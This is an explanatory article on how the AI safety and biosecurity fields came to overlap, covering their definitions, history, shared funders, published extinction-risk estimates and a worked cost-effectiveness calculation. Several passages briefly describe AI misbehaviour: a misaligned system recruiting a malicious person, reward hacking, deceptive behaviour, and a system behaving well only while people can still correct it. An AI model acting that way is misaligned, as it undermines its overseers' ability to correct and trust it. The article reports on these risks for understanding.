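# How the AI safety and biosecurity communities came to overlap

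## What AI safety and biosecurity are

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Biosecurity is work to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, especially the making or release of dangerous pathogens. Biosecurity developed over about a century, through arms-control treaties, laboratory oversight and government biodefence agencies. AI safety is about twenty-five years old and came out of philosophy, computer science and internet forums. The two fields now share donors, staff and much of their vocabulary, although their members come from different professions and work quite differently.

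### AI safety

People in AI safety disagree about where the field ends. On the simplest account, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this account appealing but argue that it conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. A second community, usually called AI ethics, also studies harms from AI, which complicates the boundary. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) notes that this community concentrates on well-documented, present-day harms, and that commentators often set the two groups against each other.

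Most technical work in AI safety deals with either misuse or misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines both terms. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, though "knowingly" is used very loosely and covers even a bias the system picked up in training. Shah and colleagues sort harms by who has the bad intent because the remedies depend on it. To prevent misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict it to vetted users, monitor for suspicious activity and guard the model against theft. To address misalignment, the developer tries to improve human oversight during training and, in case that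 fails, also treats the system as an untrusted insider, an approach borrowed from computer security. Some scenarios involve both, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it.

Progress on alignment can make misuse worse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, but that some approaches could in principle avoid the tradeoff.

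Biological risks from AI are mostly risks of misuse, because a chatbot that helps someone plan a biological attack may be working as its user wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, lists biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

### Biosecurity

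The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) gives the standard definitions of biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. Biosecurity means protecting and controlling biological material, and the related equipment, skills and data, to prevent unauthorised access, theft, misuse or release. The two overlap in practice because locked doors, inventories and staff training serve both purposes, and WHO calls biosafety and biosecurity inseparable. WHO also cautions that "biosecurity" has another meaning in farming and environmental science, where it refers to keeping out invasive species and managing modified organisms.

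Public health is much wider than biosafety or biosecurity. It deals with disease from any source, and biosafety and biosecurity together make up only one of the 19 technical areas in the external evaluations that countries undergo under the International Health Regulations. The people in biosecurity who overlap with AI safety use the word "biosecurity" more broadly than a laboratory officer would. They include preparing for engineered pandemics, for instance with respirators and cleaner indoor air, which many health officials would call public health.

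### Where the two fields came from

Biosecurity began as a matter between states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons, following their use in the First World War (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which entered into force in 1975, also banned states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling them (*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, 2024). Governments are still arguing over how to strengthen the convention. A working group of the member states finished its ninth session on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and by the following week its draft report had reached a seventh revision. The tenth session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026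 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*).

An early step in laboratory oversight came in 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for putting DNA from one organism into another. Scientists had called for a halt to such experiments until someone had assessed the risks and set safety guidelines. They faced the problem now called dual-use research. Such research is done for benefit, but its results could also do harm, and restricting the harm tends to restrict the benefit too. In 2004 the Fink Report, from the US National Academies, listed seven experimental outcomes of particular concern.

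Attacks by small groups then drew in police and defence agencies. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) describes two American cases. In 1984, members of a religious commune contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to several targets and killed five people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to use anthrax in 1993. Defence agencies still fund work in the field, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the WHO guidance.

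Concern about losing control of machines is older than the field of AI safety. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing. The organised effort started around 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. For most of this period academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal.

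The field became more technical in the mid-2010s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the philosophical concern into a research agenda. The agenda's five problems included reward hacking, where a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task, and distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. Conferences also helped, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) singles out one in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and one in January 2017 that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which share a name with the recombinant DNA conference.

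Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, supplied much of the money and many of the recruits. Its members at first focused on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Many later prioritized existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and they counted advanced AI and engineered pandemics among them. According to Transformer, the movement accounts for a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety.

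The main funder of the outlet that made this judgement, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close ties to effective altruism, but the article still criticises the arrangement. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises similar complaints from scholars, who say these ties have made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices.

### Working habits

Judging by the list of contributors to the WHO guidance, most biosecurity specialists work for public health agencies, national virology institutes, government laboratories or universities, and a few work for defence institutions. AI safety researchers work mainly for the companies that build the models or for non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Fewer are at universities, partly because universities cannot afford to train the most advanced systems. AI safety researchers are therefore quite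 likely to be paid by the company whose product they study, or through a grant from one of a small number of donors.

The two fields also publish differently. A biology experiment may take years, and its results go to a journal. The WHO guidance went through an advisory group and two rounds of review, and outside contributors had to declare their interests. AI safety researchers post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) and discuss them on forums such as LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, so even a fast conference is too slow for him.

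The two fields differ less clearly on secrecy. Biosecurity specialists take for granted that some true information is dangerous to spread, and call this an information hazard. WHO asks laboratories to consider whether a project's data, methods or results could help someone cause harm, and wants an institutional committee to review the riskiest work, with a national regulator above it. Much of the relevant government data is classified. People on AI safety forums usually share their work, while the companies hold back results for commercial reasons. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over staff publications from about 2022, and one former OpenAI employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about optics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for reform, would make public sharing of research artefacts mandatory,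 which would conflict with biosecurity practice if applied to biology laboratories without exceptions.

Both fields try to prevent disasters, so neither can wait for them to happen to gather evidence. Biosecurity analysts have the record of past weapons programmes and attacks, but otherwise depend heavily on expert judgement. Law and ethics rule out the most direct experiments, so researchers run harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. AI safety researchers can test the system itself. They measure its abilities, try to break its safeguards, and may assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. But Shah and colleagues concede an "evidence dilemma", in which preparation has to begin before anyone has clear evidence of the dangerous capabilities. Forecasts and thought experiments therefore have a large role, and Ahmed and colleagues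 count forecasting and prize competitions among the field's central activities. The lack of clear evidence also makes errors more likely, and Transformer cites a paper warning that researchers who study deceptive behaviour in AI may over-interpret what they see, as some researchers on ape language did fifty years ago.

### Two kinds of AI model

Discussions of AI and biology often conflate two kinds of system. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and can explain, summarise, plan and troubleshoot on almost any subject. A biological design tool learns from biological data such as protein or genome sequences. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other tools propose new proteins.

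Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models could give more people, mainly novices, access to knowledge and abilities that already exist. Design tools might one day let a skilled user make something worse than what exists, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes as raising the ceiling of capabilities. Researchers have already used AI models of DNA to write whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, stress that this is far from a weapon. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, and they point out that a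 novel sequence need not be harmful.

Language models and design tools also need different controls. Training a leading language model costs so much that few companies do it, and those companies can filter what users ask, except where they have released the model for anyone to download. Design tools come from many more places. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, and Bengio and colleagues report a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. The distinction is blurring because language models can now operate design tools for users.

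### Why biological attacks have been difficult

Using a pathogen in an attack takes much more than knowing about it. Analysts describe the process as a chain of steps. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* adopts a version in which an attacker forms an intention, makes a plan, obtains biological data, produces the physical agent, tests it and releases it. If p₁ to p₆ are the chances of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing the whole chain is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

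Help with an easy step therefore adds little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises the chance of making a workable plan from 80% to 96%. The overall chance goes up by a fifth. If some other aid raises the chance of completing a physical step from 5% to 10%, the overall chance doubles. The paper rates the first three steps as easy and making and testing the agent as hard. But according to the paper, nobody has the data to estimate the real probabilities, and actual plots may skip steps.

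The hard steps require expertise, materials and practical skill. Even states with large budgets struggled with production and delivery in the Second World War. Equipment and ingredients cost money, and some suppliers, including many makers of synthetic DNA, check their customers. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire only by doing a procedure many times and seeing it go wrong. Peppin and colleagues mention estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, though this figure is best treated as a rough guess. But much of what an attacker would need is ordinary equipment for medicine and agriculture, so bad intentions are hard to spot.

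Researchers disagree about how far AI lowers these barriers. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence up to September 2026 as showing that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones, but they also cite an analysis that argues others have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge.

### The overlap

As defined above, the two fields overlap only where a language model or a design tool could help someone carry out a biological attack, but the two communities have much more in common. Some of the same donors, many of them close to effective altruism, fund both. People move between the fields, and a number of organisations employ staff for both. The communities share concepts such as the information hazard and global catastrophic risk (the risk of harm on a worldwide scale), and they campaign together for checks on orders of synthetic DNA. AI companies' own rules now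 cover biology too, and in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The question is how much of this closeness comes from the danger itself, and how much from a fairly small set of people and donors who took up both causes early.

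## Why the two risks are grouped together

Writers grouped AI with engineered pathogens about twenty years before anyone tested a chatbot on biology questions. They did so because each might harm people everywhere at once, and they came to call such dangers global catastrophic risks. This reasoning applies whether or not AI makes pathogens more dangerous, which helps explain why the two communities were close before they shared much technical work.

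### How the category formed

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought that small groups could use these new technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products might copy themselves and spread. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

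Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classified risks by how many people they threaten, how badly each person would suffer, and how probable they are. An existential risk is at the extreme of the first two. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees discussed at length how biology could be misused or mishandled, and gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Later writers have repeated his estimate loosely. Bostrom (2009) reported it as humanity's odds of surviving the century. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported it as a 50% chance of human extinction, a much stronger claim than Rees's about civilisation. The literature was still tiny in 2009, when Bostrom counted one major paper, his own, and three serious books on existential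 risk.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) then provided something like a textbook on the wider category. It collected chapters on AI, biotechnology, natural plagues, nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers. It defined a global catastrophe loosely, so that ten million deaths would count but ten thousand would not.

Participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 5% for human extinction from superintelligent AI and 2% for extinction from the single worst engineered pandemic. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology also got 5%, though neither community pays them much attention now. The median estimate for killing a billion people was higher for an engineered pandemic (10%) than for AI (5%). But for AI, the medians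 for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same, so respondents apparently expected that an AI disaster that large would kill everyone.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) defines a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) as an event, whether natural, deliberate or accidental, in which biological agents could cause a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and companies together could not control. The announcement places GCBRs alongside nuclear war, climate change and AI, which others had already named as global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, which also funded AI safety, paid for the work.

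The Johns Hopkins definition has no minimum death toll, and other authors use different thresholds. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 100 million deaths for a global catastrophe. Gregory Lewis, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, chose about 10% of humanity, roughly eight times as many. He did so in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), written for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines the event as one that severely damages civilisation and might threaten its long-term survival. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues note in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that scholars also disagree about past epidemics, which some regard as the only historical examples of global catastrophic risks and others exclude.

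The philosopher Toby Ord brought the category to a general readership in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human aims and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, compared with 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. By 2025 the grouping was also being used in ordinary risk analysis. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* lists AI and biological threats among the standard examples of global catastrophic risk, citing Ord along with Bostrom and Cirkovic.

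### The argument for grouping them

The argument starts with the idea that if a few rare events cause most of the deaths, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should look at those events first. Casualties in war and terrorism do seem to follow this pattern, and the September 11 attacks account for most American deaths from terrorism. AI and engineered pathogens could both in theory cause deaths on a very large scale, but the evidence differs. 80,000 Hours estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2.5–5% of the world's population and the Black Death about 10%, though it warns that historical death tolls are very uncertain. AI has no such record, so the case for an AI catastrophe rests on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. On the other hand, Lewis thinks most of the biological danger falls short of extinction, whereas a large part of the AI danger is extinction or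 a permanent loss of control.

The next step in the argument is that these risks are neglected. A country that prevents a worldwide disaster pays the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, because most of the people who might benefit live elsewhere or have not been born. Economists call such a benefit a global public good and expect both markets and governments to supply too little of it. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the moral duties of states, cites the poorly coordinated response to COVID-19 as an example of this problem.

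Both risks are neglected, but in different ways. The US government planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, when the world was spending tens of millions a year on AI safety. Lewis argued that biological catastrophe was still neglected because most of the money went to smaller threats, and he noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had about three full-time staff. AI safety had much less money in 2020, but his comparison predates ChatGPT and the governments' summit at Bletchley Park. Commercial incentives also differ. Companies earn money by making AI more capable, so competition can increase the danger, while firms have no comparable incentive to make pathogens more harmful.

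Joy's point about small groups holds better for biology than for AI. Lewis expects each dangerous technique to be available at first only to sophisticated actors such as states, and then to spread until almost anyone with bad intentions could use it. The number of people who might cause a disaster therefore grows even if the technique does not improve. The most advanced AI has instead become concentrated in the few companies that can afford to train it. Small groups can still misuse a finished model, but a misaligned system would most likely come from a large company. Monitoring a handful of companies requires a very different policy from monitoring thousands of laboratories.

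The last step in the argument is that people usually make technology safe by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Bostrom made this a central point in 2002. In biology, this applies only to the most extreme pandemics, because governments can learn from smaller outbreaks; Yassif and colleagues call COVID-19 a warning shot. Those lessons could be incomplete, since an engineered pathogen might not resemble earlier ones, but a respirator that works in a moderate pandemic should also work in a severe one. The argument fits misalignment better. Many AI safety researchers fear that a system might behave well only as long as people can correct it. If that happened, a long record of fixing smaller problems would not show that the system was safe.

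None of these steps involves AI helping anyone make a pathogen. In August 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin asked Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had moved from Oxford to run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, why he did not consider AI risk at least ten times more important than biological risk. Snyder-Beattie compared probabilities and said that biological risk was tractable and neglected, with fewer than 100 people working full-time on the worst cases. Wiblin said he had expected him to argue that the two risks were connected. Snyder-Beattie agreed that they were, and the two discussed AI systems that help terrorists or threaten humanity with biological weapons. That connection is now a strong reason to work on both risks together, but people had already grouped them for other reasons.

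### A worked calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie put numbers on the argument in 2017. They wanted to know whether money spent against human extinction from biological weapons buys more than money spent against ordinary attacks. Their formula is:

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the fraction of the risk that the programme removes.

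For C they used $250 billion, their estimate of the cost over a century of bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that such a programme would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, so they set R at 20% for ordinary attacks. They cut R to 1% for extinction because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design around medical countermeasures. For L they assumed that Earth would otherwise support a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about the lifespan of *Homo erectus*. That gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, which they rounded down to 10¹⁶.

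N is the hardest term to estimate, and the paper does so in three ways. One uses the Oxford survey, which gave a range of 0.05% to 2% per century. The two ends of that range answer separate questions: 0.05% was the median for natural pandemics, and 2% was the median for engineered ones.

For another estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started with a consultancy's assessment that laboratory accidents in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. This gives an extinction risk of 0.00016% to 0.008% per century.

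They also extrapolated from the sizes of past terrorist attacks and wars. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern continued without limit, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a one in ten chance that a disaster of that size ends in extinction, the risk of extinction is 0.014% per century. The same method gave 0.005% for biological warfare.

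With the survey's 2%, the programme saves 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01 = 2 × 10¹² expected life-years, so its $250 billion cost comes to 12.5 cents per life-year. The lowest estimate, 0.00016%, gives about $1,600. Against an attack that kills between 10,000 and 100,000 people, expected once a century, the same programme costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million per life-year. Even on the lowest estimate, preventing extinction saves at least 100 times as many expected life-years per dollar.

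Since N is in the denominator, a risk ten times lower makes each life-year cost ten times as much. That matters little while L is 10¹⁶, and leaving out future generations has a far larger effect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the number of people alive at 7 billion and value each life saved at 50 years, so counting only the present generation gives L = 3.5 × 10¹¹, almost 30,000 times smaller. The table applies both changes to their figures.

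| Extinction risk per century | Future people count | Future people count, risk ten times lower | Only people alive now | Only people alive now, risk ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (survey, engineered pandemic) | $0.125 | $1.25 | $3,600 | $36,000 |
| 0.014% (terrorism extrapolated) | $18 | $180 | $510,000 | $5.1 million |
| 0.00016% (laboratory model, low end) | $1,600 | $16,000 | $45 million | $450 million |

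Rich countries typically consider health spending reasonable if it costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life. Every figure in the table is below that limit if future people count. If only people alive today count, the programme meets the limit only when the risk of extinction is above about 0.07% per century, or 1 in 1,400. Even this estimate is generous to the programme, because many people alive today would die of something else before a catastrophe late in the century.

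Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a milder change, keeping future people but discounting costs and benefits by 1% to 5% a year. The survey's estimates then gave $770 to $52,000 per life-year and still passed. The estimates from laboratories and past attacks gave $110,000 to $16 million and failed, and they say ordinary healthcare would be a better use of money in those cases. They maintain that preventing the worst attacks is still more cost-effective than preventing attacks with few casualties. This is true for attacks that kill a handful of people, but $16 million is well above their own figure for an attack that kills 10,000.

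So whether the risk is 2% or 0.2% matters little to a person who gives future generations full weight, but the conclusion of someone who cares mainly about people alive today depends on which published estimate they accept.

### The published estimates

The largest attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it brought together specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.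 "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

The disagreement was widest on AI. AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. Their estimates for extinction by AI were 3% and 0.4%. Superforecasters put the chance of a pathogen catastrophe at 1.8%, with slightly less than half of that from engineered pathogens, but the chance of extinction by pathogens at only about 0.01%. They considered the two risks about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more than thirty times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The organisers asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the main tournament. Fourteen biorisk specialists answered before it and seven after, too few for their median to be very informative.

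Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, and later events have not settled the argument. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had assigned probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that AI systems reached, while superforecasters had assigned 7% to 20%. But across all 38 questions the groups did about equally well, and a good forecast of test scores is only weak evidence about extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that if humanity is still alive in 2100, that will hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate.

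The summary of Snyder-Beattie's interview with Wiblin gives his estimate of the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe "in our lifetimes" as 1–3%. In the conversation, he gave that figure for a catastrophe that would "actually threaten human survival", which is broader than extinction, though he agreed when Wiblin rephrased it as everyone dying. The estimate is a personal judgement, and even 1% is about 70 times the highest estimate that he and Millett calculated from laboratory accidents, past attacks and wars. They had said those estimates left out the main source of future risk, which is better and cheaper biotechnology. For AI, he used 30% only as an example of what someone might believe.

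| Source | What the number measures | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction before 2100, median at a conference on these risks | 2% engineered, 0.05% natural | 5% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction per century, from accident rates and past attacks and wars | 0.00016% to 0.014% | none given |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe in 100 years, including permanent collapse | 1 in 30 engineered | 1 in 10 |
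| Lewis, in 80,000 Hours | Man-made global catastrophe this century, roughly a tenth of humanity dead | about 1% or more | "greater", no number |
| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 1.8% (superforecasters) | 2% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | about 0.01% (superforecasters) | 0.4% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) |
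| Snyder-Beattie, to Wiblin | Extinction, or a threat to human survival, in our lifetimes | 1–3% | none of his own |

Estimates of the probability of extinction from biological threats range from 0.00016% to 3%, a factor of almost 20,000. Most sources that cover both risks give AI the higher probability, and the gap is widest for extinction. The high biological estimates come from people who study catastrophic risk or fund work on it, and the low ones come from generalist forecasters and from models based on past events.

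### Objections to the numbers and to the category

Lewis accepts that biological catastrophe deserves priority but finds the numerical evidence for it weak. Writing for 80,000 Hours, he advises readers to give the Oxford survey little weight, since nobody had checked the respondents' calibration and their answers varied widely. Sandberg and Bostrom had themselves warned that they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Lewis considers the extrapolation from past attacks an enormous leap, because a power law always gives gigantic events some probability, and real attacks may stop following it long before 5 billion deaths. He also finds it optimistic of the World Bank to assume that better health systems would prevent 20% of pandemics. If they prevented only 10%, he calculates, the ordinary benefits would roughly equal the cost.

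He replies that poor evidence should not reassure us. Humanity has survived natural disease for some 200,000 years, so the natural risk must be low, but we have no such record for engineered pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that when an estimate is extremely low, uncertainty about it usually means that the real risk is higher, because the estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. This is a fair answer to someone who is confident in 0.00016%, but it gives much less support to 3%, which could easily be wrong in either direction.

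The philosopher David Thorstad goes further, arguing in a series of essays called "Exaggerating the Risks" that biological threats are much less likely to cause human extinction than effective altruists claim. He thinks a terrible pandemic is possible, but argues that one with no survivors would have to reach isolated populations and defeat every public health measure, and that very few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone. He also objects that prominent estimates such as Ord's have little published argument behind them.

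Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede most of the biological points, accepting that remote populations, rare genetic resistance and the usual trade-off between deadliness and spread are good reasons for scepticism. They reply that these make the risk small but not zero, and by their calculations a small risk is enough to matter. Others would add that a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would be nearly as bad as extinction. Lewis is unsure how likely that is, since even a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 78 million, who would know far more than their prehistoric ancestors did. Part of the case for higher estimates may also rest on details that biosecurity specialists withhold as information hazards, which may be responsible but leaves outsiders unable to check the estimates.

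In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad raises a separate objection to the arithmetic. Calculations like the one above assume that humanity will survive for a million years or more if it avoids this catastrophe. But people who believe in high existential risk usually believe in several such risks. If, for example, all causes together carried a constant 20% chance of extinction per century, humanity could expect about five more centuries. L would fall from 10¹⁶ to about 5 × 10¹², and the lowest cost per life-year would rise from 12.5 cents to $250. At the lowest estimate of biological risk, a life-year would cost about $3 million. Pessimism about AI therefore makes preventing a pandemic less valuable, which is awkward for a community that worries about both. The usual reply, which Ord favours, is that the danger is concentrated in the next century or two and will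 fall sharply if humanity gets through. The enormous value of the future then depends on that prediction as well as on the risk estimates.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in existential risk research, criticised the field's foundations in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that much of the field depends on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines a hope that technology will transform humanity, an ethics that adds up welfare across all people, and a strong priority for the far future. Few people hold all three views, they argued, but definitions of existential risk that include a failure to reach humanity's potential are based on them, and a small, unrepresentative group then judges which dangers matter for everyone. They also objected to the field's reliance on speculative probabilities and to its habit of studying hazards one by one, even though societies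 also differ in how vulnerable they are. They wanted a wider range of people and approaches, and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

Independent evidence supports the complaint about membership. For *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries during 2017 and found no shared idea of what a GCBR is. Concern about such risks was confined to a small set of scientists and organisations, mainly in Europe and the United States. Some interviewees thought the term could divide rich countries from poor ones, since it usually leaves out the infectious diseases that already kill people in the Global South. The people who supply the probabilities are also a selected group, since those who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably already thought the risk was high.

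Defenders can answer that the case does not depend on the contested philosophy. Lewis repeated the calculation counting only people alive now, assuming a 1% risk over the century and a programme costing $1 billion a year. The result was $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, which is within what rich countries pay for healthcare. This answer works only if the 1% is about right, and that estimate comes from the same small circle. Schoch-Spana and colleagues suggested a more practical remedy, advising advocates to talk about "pandemics", a word that people everywhere understand, and to emphasise the everyday benefits of preparing for them. Advocates who took this advice would present their cause as part of public health and have no obvious reason to mention AI.

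## Who pays for both fields

For most of the past decade, Open Philanthropy has been the main private funder of work on catastrophic risks from both AI and biology. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Since late 2025, OpenAI, the foundation that controls it, and Anthropic have also begun to support biosecurity on a large scale.

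### One list of causes

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism. It chose causes before looking for grantees. For each cause, its staff asked how much harm the problem could do, how little other people were spending on it, and how much extra money would achieve. Around 2015 they applied these tests to a list of global catastrophic risks that also included nuclear war, geomagnetic storms and geoengineering. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI did well, for much the same reasons that Bostrom and others had given for grouping them, and both became focus areas. Coefficient Giving says in *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* that its biosecurity work began five years before COVID-19. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to Elon Musk's $10 million for a round of AI safety research that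 followed the Puerto Rico conference.

The two programmes have separate teams and budgets, so biosecurity applicants do not have to persuade the AI team. But both teams look for work on the worst outcomes, which gives a public health institute applying for a biosecurity grant a reason to write about pandemics that could end civilisation, and a computer science department applying for an AI grant a reason to write about loss of control. An organisation that studies one risk can also take up the other without finding a new donor. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie had written their cost-effectiveness paper, about £13 million for work that covered AI, biosecurity and long-range strategy.

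More recently, each programme has begun citing the other's subject when arguing for more funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, opens with the claim that leading AI systems outperform human experts on virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. In its spring 2026 call for proposals, the biosecurity team cited both the misuse of AI and AI acting on its own as reasons to spend more, and faster.

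### How much each field receives

Coefficient's biosecurity fund lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, an average of about $24 million a year over eleven years. Its team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, roughly four times that average. Besides AI, the team cited the danger of mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria.

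The best comparison of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety and biosecurity is a few years old. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese counted about $336 million in published Open Philanthropy grants for AI safety since the programme began. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants had reached about $191 million by February 2024. On those figures, AI safety had received about 1.8 times as much. Which grants count as AI safety is partly a matter of judgement, and both programmes have grown since.

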